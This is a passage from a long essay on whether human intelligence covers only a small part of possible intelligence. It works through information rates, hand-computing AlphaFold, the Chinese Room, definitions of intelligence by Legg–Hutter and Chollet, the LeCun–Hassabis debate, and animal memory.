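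Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he told the New York Times (quoted in the blog post *Humans (seem to) process information at 10 bits per second*, 2024). He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second".

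In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) uses the Rubik's cube to explain why the measured rate is so low. A skilled solver makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next. For each turn, the brain must also position the fingers, adjust the grip and correct small errors by touch, but these aren't counted separately because they all serve one choice. Jiang leaves open whether people have a faster internal stream of plans that never shows up in behaviour.

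The rate at which people process information may not be constant either. In 1952 William Hick found that the time people took to make a choice rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, which implies a fixed rate in bits. But *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* found that people following a moving target processed surprises at a higher rate as the task got harder. *Information Theory and Cognition* notes that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, warned against applying it too freely outside engineering.

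The estimate of 10 bits a second has one main weakness for the argument about proteins, which is that it counts choices and not the work behind them. Deciding whether 1,000,003 is a prime number, for example, produces an answer of at most 1 bit. The obvious method is to divide it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000, which takes a person nearly an hour at 20 seconds per division. That is a lot of calculation, but counting only the answer gives a rate of about 0.0003 bits a second. So 10 bits a second limits how fast a person can take in a problem and report an answer, but it doesn't measure how much calculation the brain does in between.

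### Applying the limits to DNA and proteins

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters, so it carries 2 bits, and reading the whole genome once means taking in 6.2 billion bits. At 10 bits a second, this takes 620 million seconds, or about 20 years without sleep. Someone who read for eight hours a day would need 59 years. Reading without sleep would take 11 years at the speed of the card-memory champion and 40 years at the speed of the binary-digit champion.

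By the end, the reader has seen each letter once but has not interpreted any of them. The calculation also assumes that the reader remembers the letters, which no one could.

But most questions about DNA don't involve the whole genome. AlphaGenome's million-letter input would take a person a little over two days to read. The coding sequence of beta-globin has only 444 letters, which a person could read within 90 seconds, yet nobody would foresee from them that one changed letter makes haemoglobin form long fibres. People read too slowly to get through a whole genome, but reading speed doesn't explain why they cannot work out the effects of a single short gene.

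With a protein, the main difficulty is memory. A chain of 100 residues carries at most about 430 bits, which a person could read in about 43 seconds. To work out its shape, a predictor has to consider which residues end up close together, and there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Someone who spent one second on each pair would finish in less than an hour and a half. By then they would have forgotten nearly all the results, which they would still need because each distance restricts the others. AlphaFold can keep all the results in its table of pairs.

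The figure of 4,950 somewhat overstates the size of the problem. Each residue's position has three coordinates, and moving or turning the whole protein does not change its shape, so 3 × 100 − 6 = 294 numbers are enough to fix all the distances. A shape and its mirror image have the same distances, so the distances alone cannot distinguish them. Even 294 is about seventy times as many items as working memory can hold, and a predictor who does not yet know the shape has no obvious way to choose the right 294.

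### Adding paper

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. To define exactly what a calculation is, the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936 what such a person does. He imagined a clerk working on a strip of paper divided into squares, with one symbol in each. The clerk looks at one square at a time. The symbol in it and the clerk's current "state of mind" determine what the clerk writes there, which way the clerk moves and which state the clerk enters next. Turing assumed that the number of symbols and states is limited.

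These rules, for example, add one to a number written in binary:

1. Start at the right-hand digit.
2. If the digit is 1, change it to 0, move one square to the left and repeat this step.
3. If the digit is 0, or the square is empty, write 1 and stop.

Starting from 1011 (eleven), the clerk writes 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (twelve). The clerk can follow the rules without knowing that the symbols are numbers.

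Turing proved that one fixed set of rules can carry out any other set that is written on the paper first. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete if it can do this with unlimited storage and time. A person with a pencil and enough paper qualifies, because they only have to look up each rule and obey it. The paper holds everything except their place in the rules and the symbol they have just read, which they can keep in mind using well under four chunks.

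Strictly speaking, neither a brain without paper nor a laptop is Turing-complete, because both have finite memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, relied on the idea that brains are approximately Turing-complete in a public exchange with Yann LeCun about whether human intelligence is general.

Turing-completeness means that a person with paper can, in principle, carry out any calculation that AlphaFold can. AlphaFold 3 starts with random positions, which the person could generate by throwing dice. Some problems have no general method of solution. Turing showed, for example, that no set of rules can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. This limit applies equally to people and machines that follow rules.

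### An AlphaFold prediction by hand

A person would need roughly 570 million years to do the calculations that AlphaFold 2 does in about a minute for a protein of 384 residues. This estimate assumes that AlphaFold 2's graphics processor does 10 trillion basic operations a second, a round figure for the hardware of the time, so one prediction takes about 6 × 10^14 operations. It also assumes that the person does one operation every ten seconds, eight hours a day, which is about a million a year. The processor figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would put the answer anywhere between 57 million and 5.7 billion years. A protein of 100 residues would take less time, but probably still millions of years.

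The person would also need the roughly 93 million numbers that the network learned in training, which would fill 186,000 pages at 500 to a page. Someone who made one mistake in every ten thousand operations would make 60 billion mistakes, so the work would need constant checking.

If all eight billion people alive shared the operations equally and never had to wait for each other's results, they would finish in about 26 days. In practice they would take longer, because each stage of the network uses the results of the one before. Even so, the "not in a lifetime" sense of "cannot" depends heavily on the assumption that one person does the work.

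The brain seems to have enough raw processing power to predict a protein's structure, but people can't assign their neurons to the job. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most about 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, less than a hundredth of a second would be enough for all the operations in AlphaFold's prediction. An operation in the brain may not be comparable with a multiplication, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the brain would need only about six seconds. Evolution and experience have set most neurons up for things like recognising faces and keeping the body upright. What a person can direct at will is slow and handles one thing at a time, which is why the hand calculation takes ten seconds per operation.

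### Executing the steps

If the clerk did finish, it is unclear whether they would have predicted the structure or only executed the steps. People did similar work in the 1790s, when the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of a huge set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second group turned them into simple instructions. Several dozen people, some of them reportedly unemployed hairdressers, then did the additions and subtractions, producing correct logarithms without needing to know what a logarithm was.

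In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used a similar case to argue against the idea that running a program is enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for answering questions in Chinese. The people outside receive sensible answers, but he understands no Chinese. His critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, instructions and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. No experiment has settled whether a system can have understanding that the person carrying out its steps lacks.

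The same question came up in the Physics Forums thread *AI-Powered AlphaFold 2*. One user compared saying that humans aren't smart enough to predict protein folding to saying that they lack the arm strength to fly, since people build AI to predict folding and aeroplanes to fly. Another user replied that people understand how aeroplanes fly but not how these AI programs reach their answers.

People know AlphaFold's method in the sense that its designers can write down every operation it performs, which is how the clerk would get the instructions. But the second user has a point, because the designers can't briefly explain what the 93 million learned numbers do in a way that would give a person an easier route to the answer.

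People can often predict something without understanding it, or the reverse. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, without knowing that the Moon's shadow causes eclipses of the Sun. Physicists understand the forces on a rolling die well but cannot tell which side will land face up. A good sign that someone understands a thing is that they can say what would happen if part of it were different. The clerk would have the position of every atom in one protein, but to work out the effect of changing a single residue, the clerk might have to do another 570 million years of arithmetic. A biochemist who knows that like charges repel could often give a rough answer at once.

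The clerk has predicted the structure in the sense that the clerk has written down a correct set of coordinates. If a right answer is enough to credit AlphaFold, it is also enough to credit the clerk and the paper. Any stricter standard for the clerk should presumably apply to AlphaFold too, and that would weaken step 1, the claim that the task requires intelligence.

### Whether some truths are closed to people

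Turing's result covers calculation. Several philosophers and scientists have asked whether a similar result holds for understanding, or whether there are things people cannot understand whatever tools they use.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any being can. He argues that if aliens could explain something that humans could not, the difference would have to be in speed or memory, because any thought is a computation and humans with tools can perform any computation. People can add both by building machines, so the difference would not be permanent. He thinks other animals could not catch up this way, because they cannot create new explanations.

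The hand-run network is a challenge to this argument. The clerk could run AlphaFold without understanding proteins, so perhaps someone could run an alien's mind on paper without understanding what the alien understands. Deutsch might answer that understanding is itself a program, and that a person with enough extra memory could run it as part of their own thinking. Searle and his critics disagreed about whether the person or the program does the understanding in such a case.

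The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In his 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?", he calls a kind of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property, and he sees no reason to expect the human mind to be free of such gaps. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know their own experiences by introspection and know brains by looking at them, and McGinn argues that neither way can supply a concept that links the two. He thinks the link exists and is natural, but that people will never find it.

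Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, proteins are a poor example of cognitive closure. Students learn all the concepts needed to predict a protein's structure, which are position, distance, charge and common descent. But a person cannot apply them to thousands of pairs at once.

Maarten Boudry, Michael Vlerick and Taner Edis accept that the brain has limits but doubt that they are final. In "The End of Science?" (2020), they accuse writers like McGinn of considering only the unaided brain. Scientists extend their brains with instruments, mathematics, metaphors, computers and one another, and they can combine these aids in endless new ways. The three also distinguish between having an accurate theory of something and grasping it intuitively. Quantum mechanics is extremely accurate, but many physicists say they cannot picture what it describes. Boudry and his co-authors think that anyone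 who claims a mystery is permanent has to show that no possible combination of aids would help.

Predicting protein structure fits their account well, since people succeeded at it by pooling work and tools. It also fits their distinction, because the network's predictions are accurate but nobody can follow in detail how it reaches them.

In a 2022 essay, "What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?", the physicist David Wolpert raises a doubt that is hard to answer. He points out that a single-celled organism cannot ask about mathematics, because it cannot have the idea of a question. People may be in the same situation with things they have never thought of. He finds it suspicious that human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. Reality may happen to suit that form, or people may be able to notice only the part of it that does.

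Tools help most when people know what problem they want to solve. Biologists could state the protein problem in a sentence decades before they could solve it, so they knew what to measure and how to check the answers. If Wolpert is right, there may be problems for which nobody will build a tool, because nobody can state them. Nobody can give an example of such a problem either, which makes the possibility hard to dismiss but also means that evidence from proteins can't support it.

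### Tools as part of a mind

All of these positions treat the brain as the thinker and the tools as aids. Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that division in "The Extended Mind" (1998). They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, and that its contents are therefore among his beliefs. They said that a process people would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

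"The Extended Mind" sets conditions for counting an outside source of information as part of someone's mind, which rule out an encyclopaedia in a library. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without checking. The paper tentatively adds a fourth condition, that he consciously accepted the information at some time in the past. A biologist who uses AlphaFold every day might meet the first two conditions. The third is doubtful, since a careful user looks at the confidence score, and a structure that the program has just produced would fail the fourth because the biologist has not yet accepted it.

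Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool can constantly affect a mind without being part of it. If they are right, Otto doesn't know where the museum is until he looks it up in the notebook.

The extended mind thesis doesn't refute step 2, which defines "unaided" as without tools. But if tools can be part of a person's mind, it is unclear why anyone should compare an unaided person with AlphaFold, which relies on databases that people built. A fair comparison would let both use the databases or let neither. The person would still lose, but the comparison would be between two ways of processing the same evidence.

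### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experiments can partly answer whether people can learn from a machine that outperforms them, and chess is a convenient game for such experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that human players did not seem to use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

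They represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with alternatives it had searched and rejected, and looked for a simple pattern of activity that separated them. They then applied two filters. The first removed concepts that another AI program could not learn from examples. The second removed concepts that patterns from human games could describe at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games, which were 27.1 per cent of those that had passed the first.

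Each grandmaster first tried to find the best continuation in four positions for each of three or four concepts. To learn the concepts, they then saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

Schut and colleagues give the results as percentages. The numbers of positions below follow from those percentages and the design.

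| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, raising their combined total from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero's line first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After seeing this line, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained why it worked. The grandmaster's score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four.

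The explanation matters more than the score because it suggests the grandmaster understood the idea and was not just copying a move. The scores alone are weak evidence because only four people took part, one of them solved only one more position than before, and the second set of positions may have been easier than the first. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from noticing that the right answer was often a move that looked unnatural.

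Because Schut and colleagues filtered for concepts that seemed teachable, the study can show that people can learn some of a superhuman system's concepts, but not how much of the total they could learn. Learning these concepts also doesn't bring a person up to AlphaZero's level, since part of its strength comes from calculating far more positions than anyone can hold in mind. The study is evidence against the view that a superhuman system's discoveries must all be beyond human understanding, but a machine could still stay ahead on speed and memory.

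In their comments on the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players had learned the idea but relied on strategies they knew better.

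## How much of possible intelligence humans cover

No grandmaster is likely to play as well as AlphaZero, however many of its ideas they learn, and no biochemist is likely to match AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes. This might mean that the two programs are more intelligent than people, or only that each is better at one task. Which of these is true affects the argument's claims that predicting a protein's shape demands intelligence (step 1) and that human abilities are a small part of possible intelligence (step 4).

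### Whether the tasks demand intelligence

A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, yet few people would call it intelligent. The case against calling a protein intelligent seems even stronger, because it folds into the right shape without a mind or a program.

But the protein and AlphaFold do different things. Forces push the protein's atoms about until they settle, much as gravity brings water to the bottom of a valley. The protein can produce only its own shape, while AlphaFold works from a written sequence and can describe the shape of a protein that nobody has made.

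The calculator is harder to dismiss, because AlphaFold works by arithmetic too. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) point out that people regarded arithmetic and memory tests as hallmarks of human intelligence until computers made them trivial, and that even chess turned out to be largely a matter of brute-force search. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) repeat a joke attributed to the computer scientist John McCarthy, that nobody calls a thing AI any more once it works. If people stop applying the word "intelligent" to a task as soon as a machine can do it, step 1 fails for every task that machines can do, and the argument fails with it. A fair test therefore needs a definition of intelligence fixed in advance.

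### Legg and Hutter's definition

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, flies and computers. They started from definitions that psychologists and other experts had given and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula, which they call universal intelligence:

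Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts on it.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. It responds to each action with new information and sometimes a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward is limited.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
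- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of program halves it.

An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit description has a weight of about one in a billion. The weight depends on the length of the description, not the difficulty of the task. An environment with very elaborate rules could still give full reward whatever the agent does.

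Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, anyone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but its fifth value is 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to do well in simple environments, which have the most weight.

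AlphaFold scores very low on this definition. Legg and Hutter discuss the similar case of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It collects a large reward in one complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, repeats the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random, because that program learns a little in almost any environment. A trained AlphaFold learns nothing from rewards, so the same reasoning applies to it. If the shortest description of the protein task took only 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, perfect performance would add roughly 10^−301 to AlphaFold's score.

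Human skills such as talking or cooking would also carry tiny weights, because the environments in which people use them take so long to describe. Most of a person's score would come from extremely simple environments. Legg and Hutter call the brain "quite specialised" because much of it processes information from the human senses. They don't know whether people would score much higher than some machine learning programs, because nobody has measured it.

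Nobody can measure universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity, K, of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates an agent's universal intelligence by averaging its results across test environments, which are short programs generated at random. The paper compares a few simple learning programs this way.

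The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for "reward correct protein structures", the protein task would have a very short description, and AlphaFold's score would rise sharply. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple languages and expect the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they admit that they have no elegant solution. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that any agent a computer can run scores close to the maximum under some choice of language. They called the measure entirely subjective. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

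The formula's maximum score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, so people and all possible machines fall short of the maximum, and nobody can calculate by how much.

### Chollet's definition

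The AI researcher François Chollet objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill. If two students score 90 per cent in an exam but one had already seen the questions, their equal marks are poor evidence of who learns better. Chollet argued that developers can similarly give a program almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from the practice. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests to measure this.

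AlphaFold started with built-in knowledge and had a lot of practice. Its skill extends to proteins with no close relative in its training data, but the finished program cannot learn anything else. The learning took place in the training procedure, which people ran and corrected.

| | Legg and Hutter's definition | Chollet's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A pocket calculator | Very low, because it has one narrow skill | None, because it acquires no skills |
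| AlphaFold after training | Very low, for the same reason | None, because it has stopped learning |
| AlphaFold's training procedure | Unknown | Some, but it needed a huge number of examples |
| A person | Unknown | High for many everyday tasks, unknown and perhaps zero for unfamiliar protein structures |

The last entry makes it hard to use Chollet's definition to dismiss AlphaFold. If people cannot learn to predict protein structures unaided from any number of examples, even a very wasteful learner is more efficient than they are at this task. Chollet largely avoids the problem by measuring intelligence over a chosen range of tasks and recommending human intelligence as the comparison. His definition is practical as a result, but it can't show how much intelligence lies outside the human range.

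Step 1 therefore holds only with a qualification. Legg and Hutter count skill at predicting protein structures as a minute part of intelligence. Chollet would say that learning to predict them takes intelligence but running the finished program doesn't.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, made the strongest recent case that humans are specialised. In December 2025, as he was leaving his post as a senior AI researcher at Meta, he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence and humans are highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange that followed. LeCun's main example was chess. He said "we suck" at it because people don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves.

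Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that the brain is general in the sense that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that people had invented chess than by how well they play it. He said that human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet had produced science and the Boeing 747.

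LeCun and three colleagues set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., February 2026). They separate two reasons for calling humans general. One is that an ordinary educated person can do many different things, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. The other is that people can train for almost any specialism, from medicine to plumbing. They think both reasons are circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it.

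To illustrate this, they say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. On this view, people cannot see their own blind spots, so they mistake the limits of their abilities for the limits of what is worth doing.

Whether Carlsen is "bad" at chess depends on the scale. His highest official rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated around 3600 on separate lists for programs. The two kinds of rating are only roughly comparable, but with a gap of 700 points Carlsen would score about 2 per cent of the points against such a program. A beginner might be rated 800, about 2,000 points below Carlsen, so on this scale Carlsen is much closer to the program than to the beginner. A scale based on the number of positions examined per second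 would put Carlsen and the beginner close together, far below the program.

Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold, whose developers concentrated the design, data and testing on one task, as an example of what specialisation can achieve. They argue that a system that had to both predict protein structures and fold laundry would probably do worse at proteins than a specialist unless it contained a specialist part. Training one network on several tasks can leave less capacity for each, although learning related tasks together can also improve performance. OpenAI's general models give this argument mixed support, since by the company's account they are weak at predicting complete structures but are competitive with specialised models on most other protein tasks.

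A diagram in the same paper shows the human domain and the AI domain as overlapping regions within a much larger space of all tasks. In the overlap, AI can match or exceed people. Each can also do some tasks that the other can't. The diagram illustrates step 4 well, but Goldfeder and colleagues did not measure the sizes of the regions.

They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing-complete, real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver" of possible problems. The estimate that an AlphaFold prediction would take 570 million years by hand supports this. Hassabis is right about what people could do in principle, but his argument doesn't show that anyone could do it in a lifetime.

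His argument about invention is stronger. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address. But writing is only about five thousand years old, so evolution can hardly have shaped the brain for reading, let alone for algebra or flying aeroplanes. People seem able to redirect abilities that evolved for other purposes, so they cover more of possible intelligence than a list of survival skills would suggest. Biologists also knew for decades that they couldn't predict protein structures, so people can notice at least some of their blind spots.

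### Counting possible tasks

LeCun had made the case with numbers some years earlier in *Yann LeCun*, an interview on the AI Podcast. He said that about a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and suggested treating each as either on or off. To recognise a pattern, the brain has to give a yes or no for every possible combination of these signals, a rule that mathematicians call a Boolean function. LeCun asked how many such functions exist and how many the visual part of the brain could compute.

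A smaller case is easier to follow. Suppose a nurse asks three yes-or-no questions, about fever, cough and rash, and then decides whether to call a doctor. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. A rule has to say "call" or "don't call" for each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. With n questions there are 2^n sets of answers and 2^(2^n) rules:

| Yes-or-no inputs | Combinations of inputs | Possible functions |
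|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10^308 |

LeCun said that a million inputs have two to the power of a million possible functions. That is the number of input combinations. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000), so he greatly understated his case. He concluded that the brain can compute only an extremely small fraction of these functions and that people are "ridiculously specialized".

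The conclusion about brains is correct, but it also applies to any machine that could exist. A device that stores m bits has at most 2^m different states, so it can represent at most 2^m different functions. To represent every function of n inputs, it needs at least 2^n bits, one for the answer to each combination of inputs. AlphaFold's 93 million learned numbers, at 32 bits each, come to about 3 billion bits. Since 32 inputs have 4.3 billion combinations, the network could represent only a tiny fraction of the functions of 32 inputs, even if those numbers could be reset in every possible way.

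| Device | Approximate storage in bits | Inputs at which it misses almost all functions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's learned numbers | 3 × 10^9 | 32 |
| A human brain, on a generous estimate | 10^15 | 50 |
| All the matter in the observable universe, as estimated by the physicist Seth Lloyd in 2002 | 10^90 | 299 |

A computer made from the entire observable universe would therefore fail with 299 inputs, and LeCun's example has a million. The share of all possible functions that people can cover is practically zero, and the same is true of any machine.

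The two shares are still very unequal, since each extra bit of storage doubles the number of functions a device might represent. But this count measures storage, which is useful to a mind and isn't the same as intelligence. By this count, the brain beats AlphaFold by an enormous margin, and a warehouse of hard disks filled with random digits could beat the brain.

Nearly all of these functions also have no pattern. The only way to describe a typical one is to list its answers, which for 50 inputs means more than a quadrillion entries. LeCun compares this with a container of gas. People can describe the gas by its pressure, volume and temperature, but the exact movements of its molecules contain far more information, which physicists treat as heat. He thinks those movements might have a strong structure that human minds are not built to perceive. If so, another kind of mind could use some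 of what people dismiss as noise, but he gives no example.

LeCun has a better illustration of specialisation, a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random order that never changes. The signals still contain all the information in the image, but neighbouring points no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because cells in the visual part of the brain mostly connect to their neighbours. Reordering the inputs would not affect a fully connected artificial network, because every input has the same links to the next layer. But such networks usually need more examples to learn from ordinary images than networks that start with local connections, so the brain's local connections are useful in a world where nearby points tend to belong to the same object.

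### No free lunch

Such assumptions are necessary because, averaged over all possible tasks, no learning method does better than any other. This result is called the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert published versions of it in the 1990s, including one with William Macready in 1997.

In the three-question example, suppose a trainee nurse knows the correct decision for seven of the eight sets of answers and has to guess the eighth. Of the 256 possible rules, only two agree with all seven known cases. One gives "call" for the eighth and the other gives "don't call". If both rules are equally likely, the trainee has a 50% chance of being right, whatever method they use.

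The result depends on treating every rule as equally likely. Suppose that all seven known decisions were "don't call", and the two remaining rules are "never call" and "never call, except in this one case". If the first takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 8, Legg and Hutter's weights are 1/8 and 1/256, which makes the first rule 32 times as likely. A trainee who chooses it will be right about 97 per cent of the time. So assuming that the world is fairly simple gives a learner an advantage if that assumption is true.

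Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that nobody can build a truly general system. They also argue informally that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing. This follows only if the tasks get equal shares. A system could give half its energy to the first task, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, and every task would get something. The theorem rules out a learner that beats all others on average over every conceivable task, but it allows one that beats people at every task anyone cares about.

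The theorem doesn't help step 4 much either. When all tasks count equally, people and machines both do no better than chance on cases they haven't seen. When simple tasks count most, nobody knows how much people cover, because nobody can calculate the weights exactly. If tasks are weighted by usefulness instead, people cover a great deal, since they can do almost all the work that other people pay for, but this is partly circular because the economy developed around human abilities. Predicting protein structures is a good example of a gap in what people can do, because it was useful for decades before anyone could do it accurately, but it is only one gap, and nobody has a list of the others. Goldfeder and colleagues propose judging AI by how quickly it learns tasks that have "utility", including tasks people can't do, but they deliberately leave open what counts as useful.

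### Whether intelligence has a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes intelligence as many kinds of thinking, each with its own range, which different minds combine in different ways. A calculator, for example, far exceeds people in one kind and lacks the rest. Talk of machines going "beyond" people usually assumes a single line instead, with insects at one end, people somewhere along it and machines further on. Kelly challenges anyone to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, by intelligence, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such order.

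Kelly makes a claim similar to step 4. He places human intelligence in a corner of the space of possible minds, much as the Earth is far from the centre of the galaxy. But astronomers can measure distances in the galaxy, and Kelly offers no way to measure distances between minds. Without one, it is hard to show whether humans are in a corner or in the middle. He concludes that future machines will be different from people but not necessarily superior to them.

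Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument for a similar view. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising failures in others. To rank such systems on one scale, someone would have to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type matters and combine the scores. They argue that any such scheme would be arbitrary, because an equally plausible one would give a very different result.

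The weight given to each task can change whether a person or an AI system scores higher overall. Suppose a person scores 9 out of 10 for conversation, 9 for folding laundry and 0 for predicting protein structures, while AlphaFold scores 0, 0 and 9. If the tasks count equally, the person averages 6 and AlphaFold 3. If predicting protein structures counts for 80 per cent and the other tasks for 10 per cent each, the person gets 1.8 and AlphaFold 7.2.

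Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that humans succeed only in a narrow range of settings. A person would achieve almost none of their goals in interstellar space, deep in the sea or inside the Earth's crust. They therefore think it is unfair to judge an AI system only in the settings that suit people. They apply the same caution to the system's mistakes. Optical illusions easily fool people, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Yet when changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice make an image-recognition program give an absurd answer, critics often take this as proof that the program understands nothing.

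Their view counts against the simplest version of the argument about proteins. One brilliant success doesn't show that a system is intelligent in general, for the same reason that one silly mistake doesn't show that it is unintelligent. They explicitly warn against inferring broad abilities from a single type of task.

Two facts make the single scale look less arbitrary than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. Legg and Hutter note that standard intelligence tests for people all measure approximately the same thing, so someone who does well on one tends to do well on the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that such a correlation would hold only for one species. But in 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a similar pattern among language models, where those that did well on one test tended to do well on many others. This could be partly because larger models have seen more text on every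 subject, but a single score still loses less information about these models than it would about a parrot and an octopus.

Two systems can also be ranked without a scale if one is at least as good as the other at every task and better at some, because it then ranks higher however anyone weights the tasks. AlphaFold and people can't be ranked this way, since each is better than the other at some tasks.

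### What animals can do that people cannot

Animals seem to show that minds can have abilities people lack, but some of the best-known examples look weaker after testing. Kelly writes that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, but doesn't mention a study. In 1991 Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman let grey squirrels bury ten hazelnuts each in an outdoor enclosure and brought them back up to 12 days later. The squirrels found more nuts at their own sites than at sites other squirrels had used, so they weren't relying on smell alone, but most people could also remember ten hiding places for 12 days. A better example is Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird that hides tens of thousands of seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later.

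Chimpanzees became famous for their memory in 2007, when Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University tested a young male called Ayumu. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touch screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu then had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He got about 80 per cent of the trials right, while university students got about 40 per cent.

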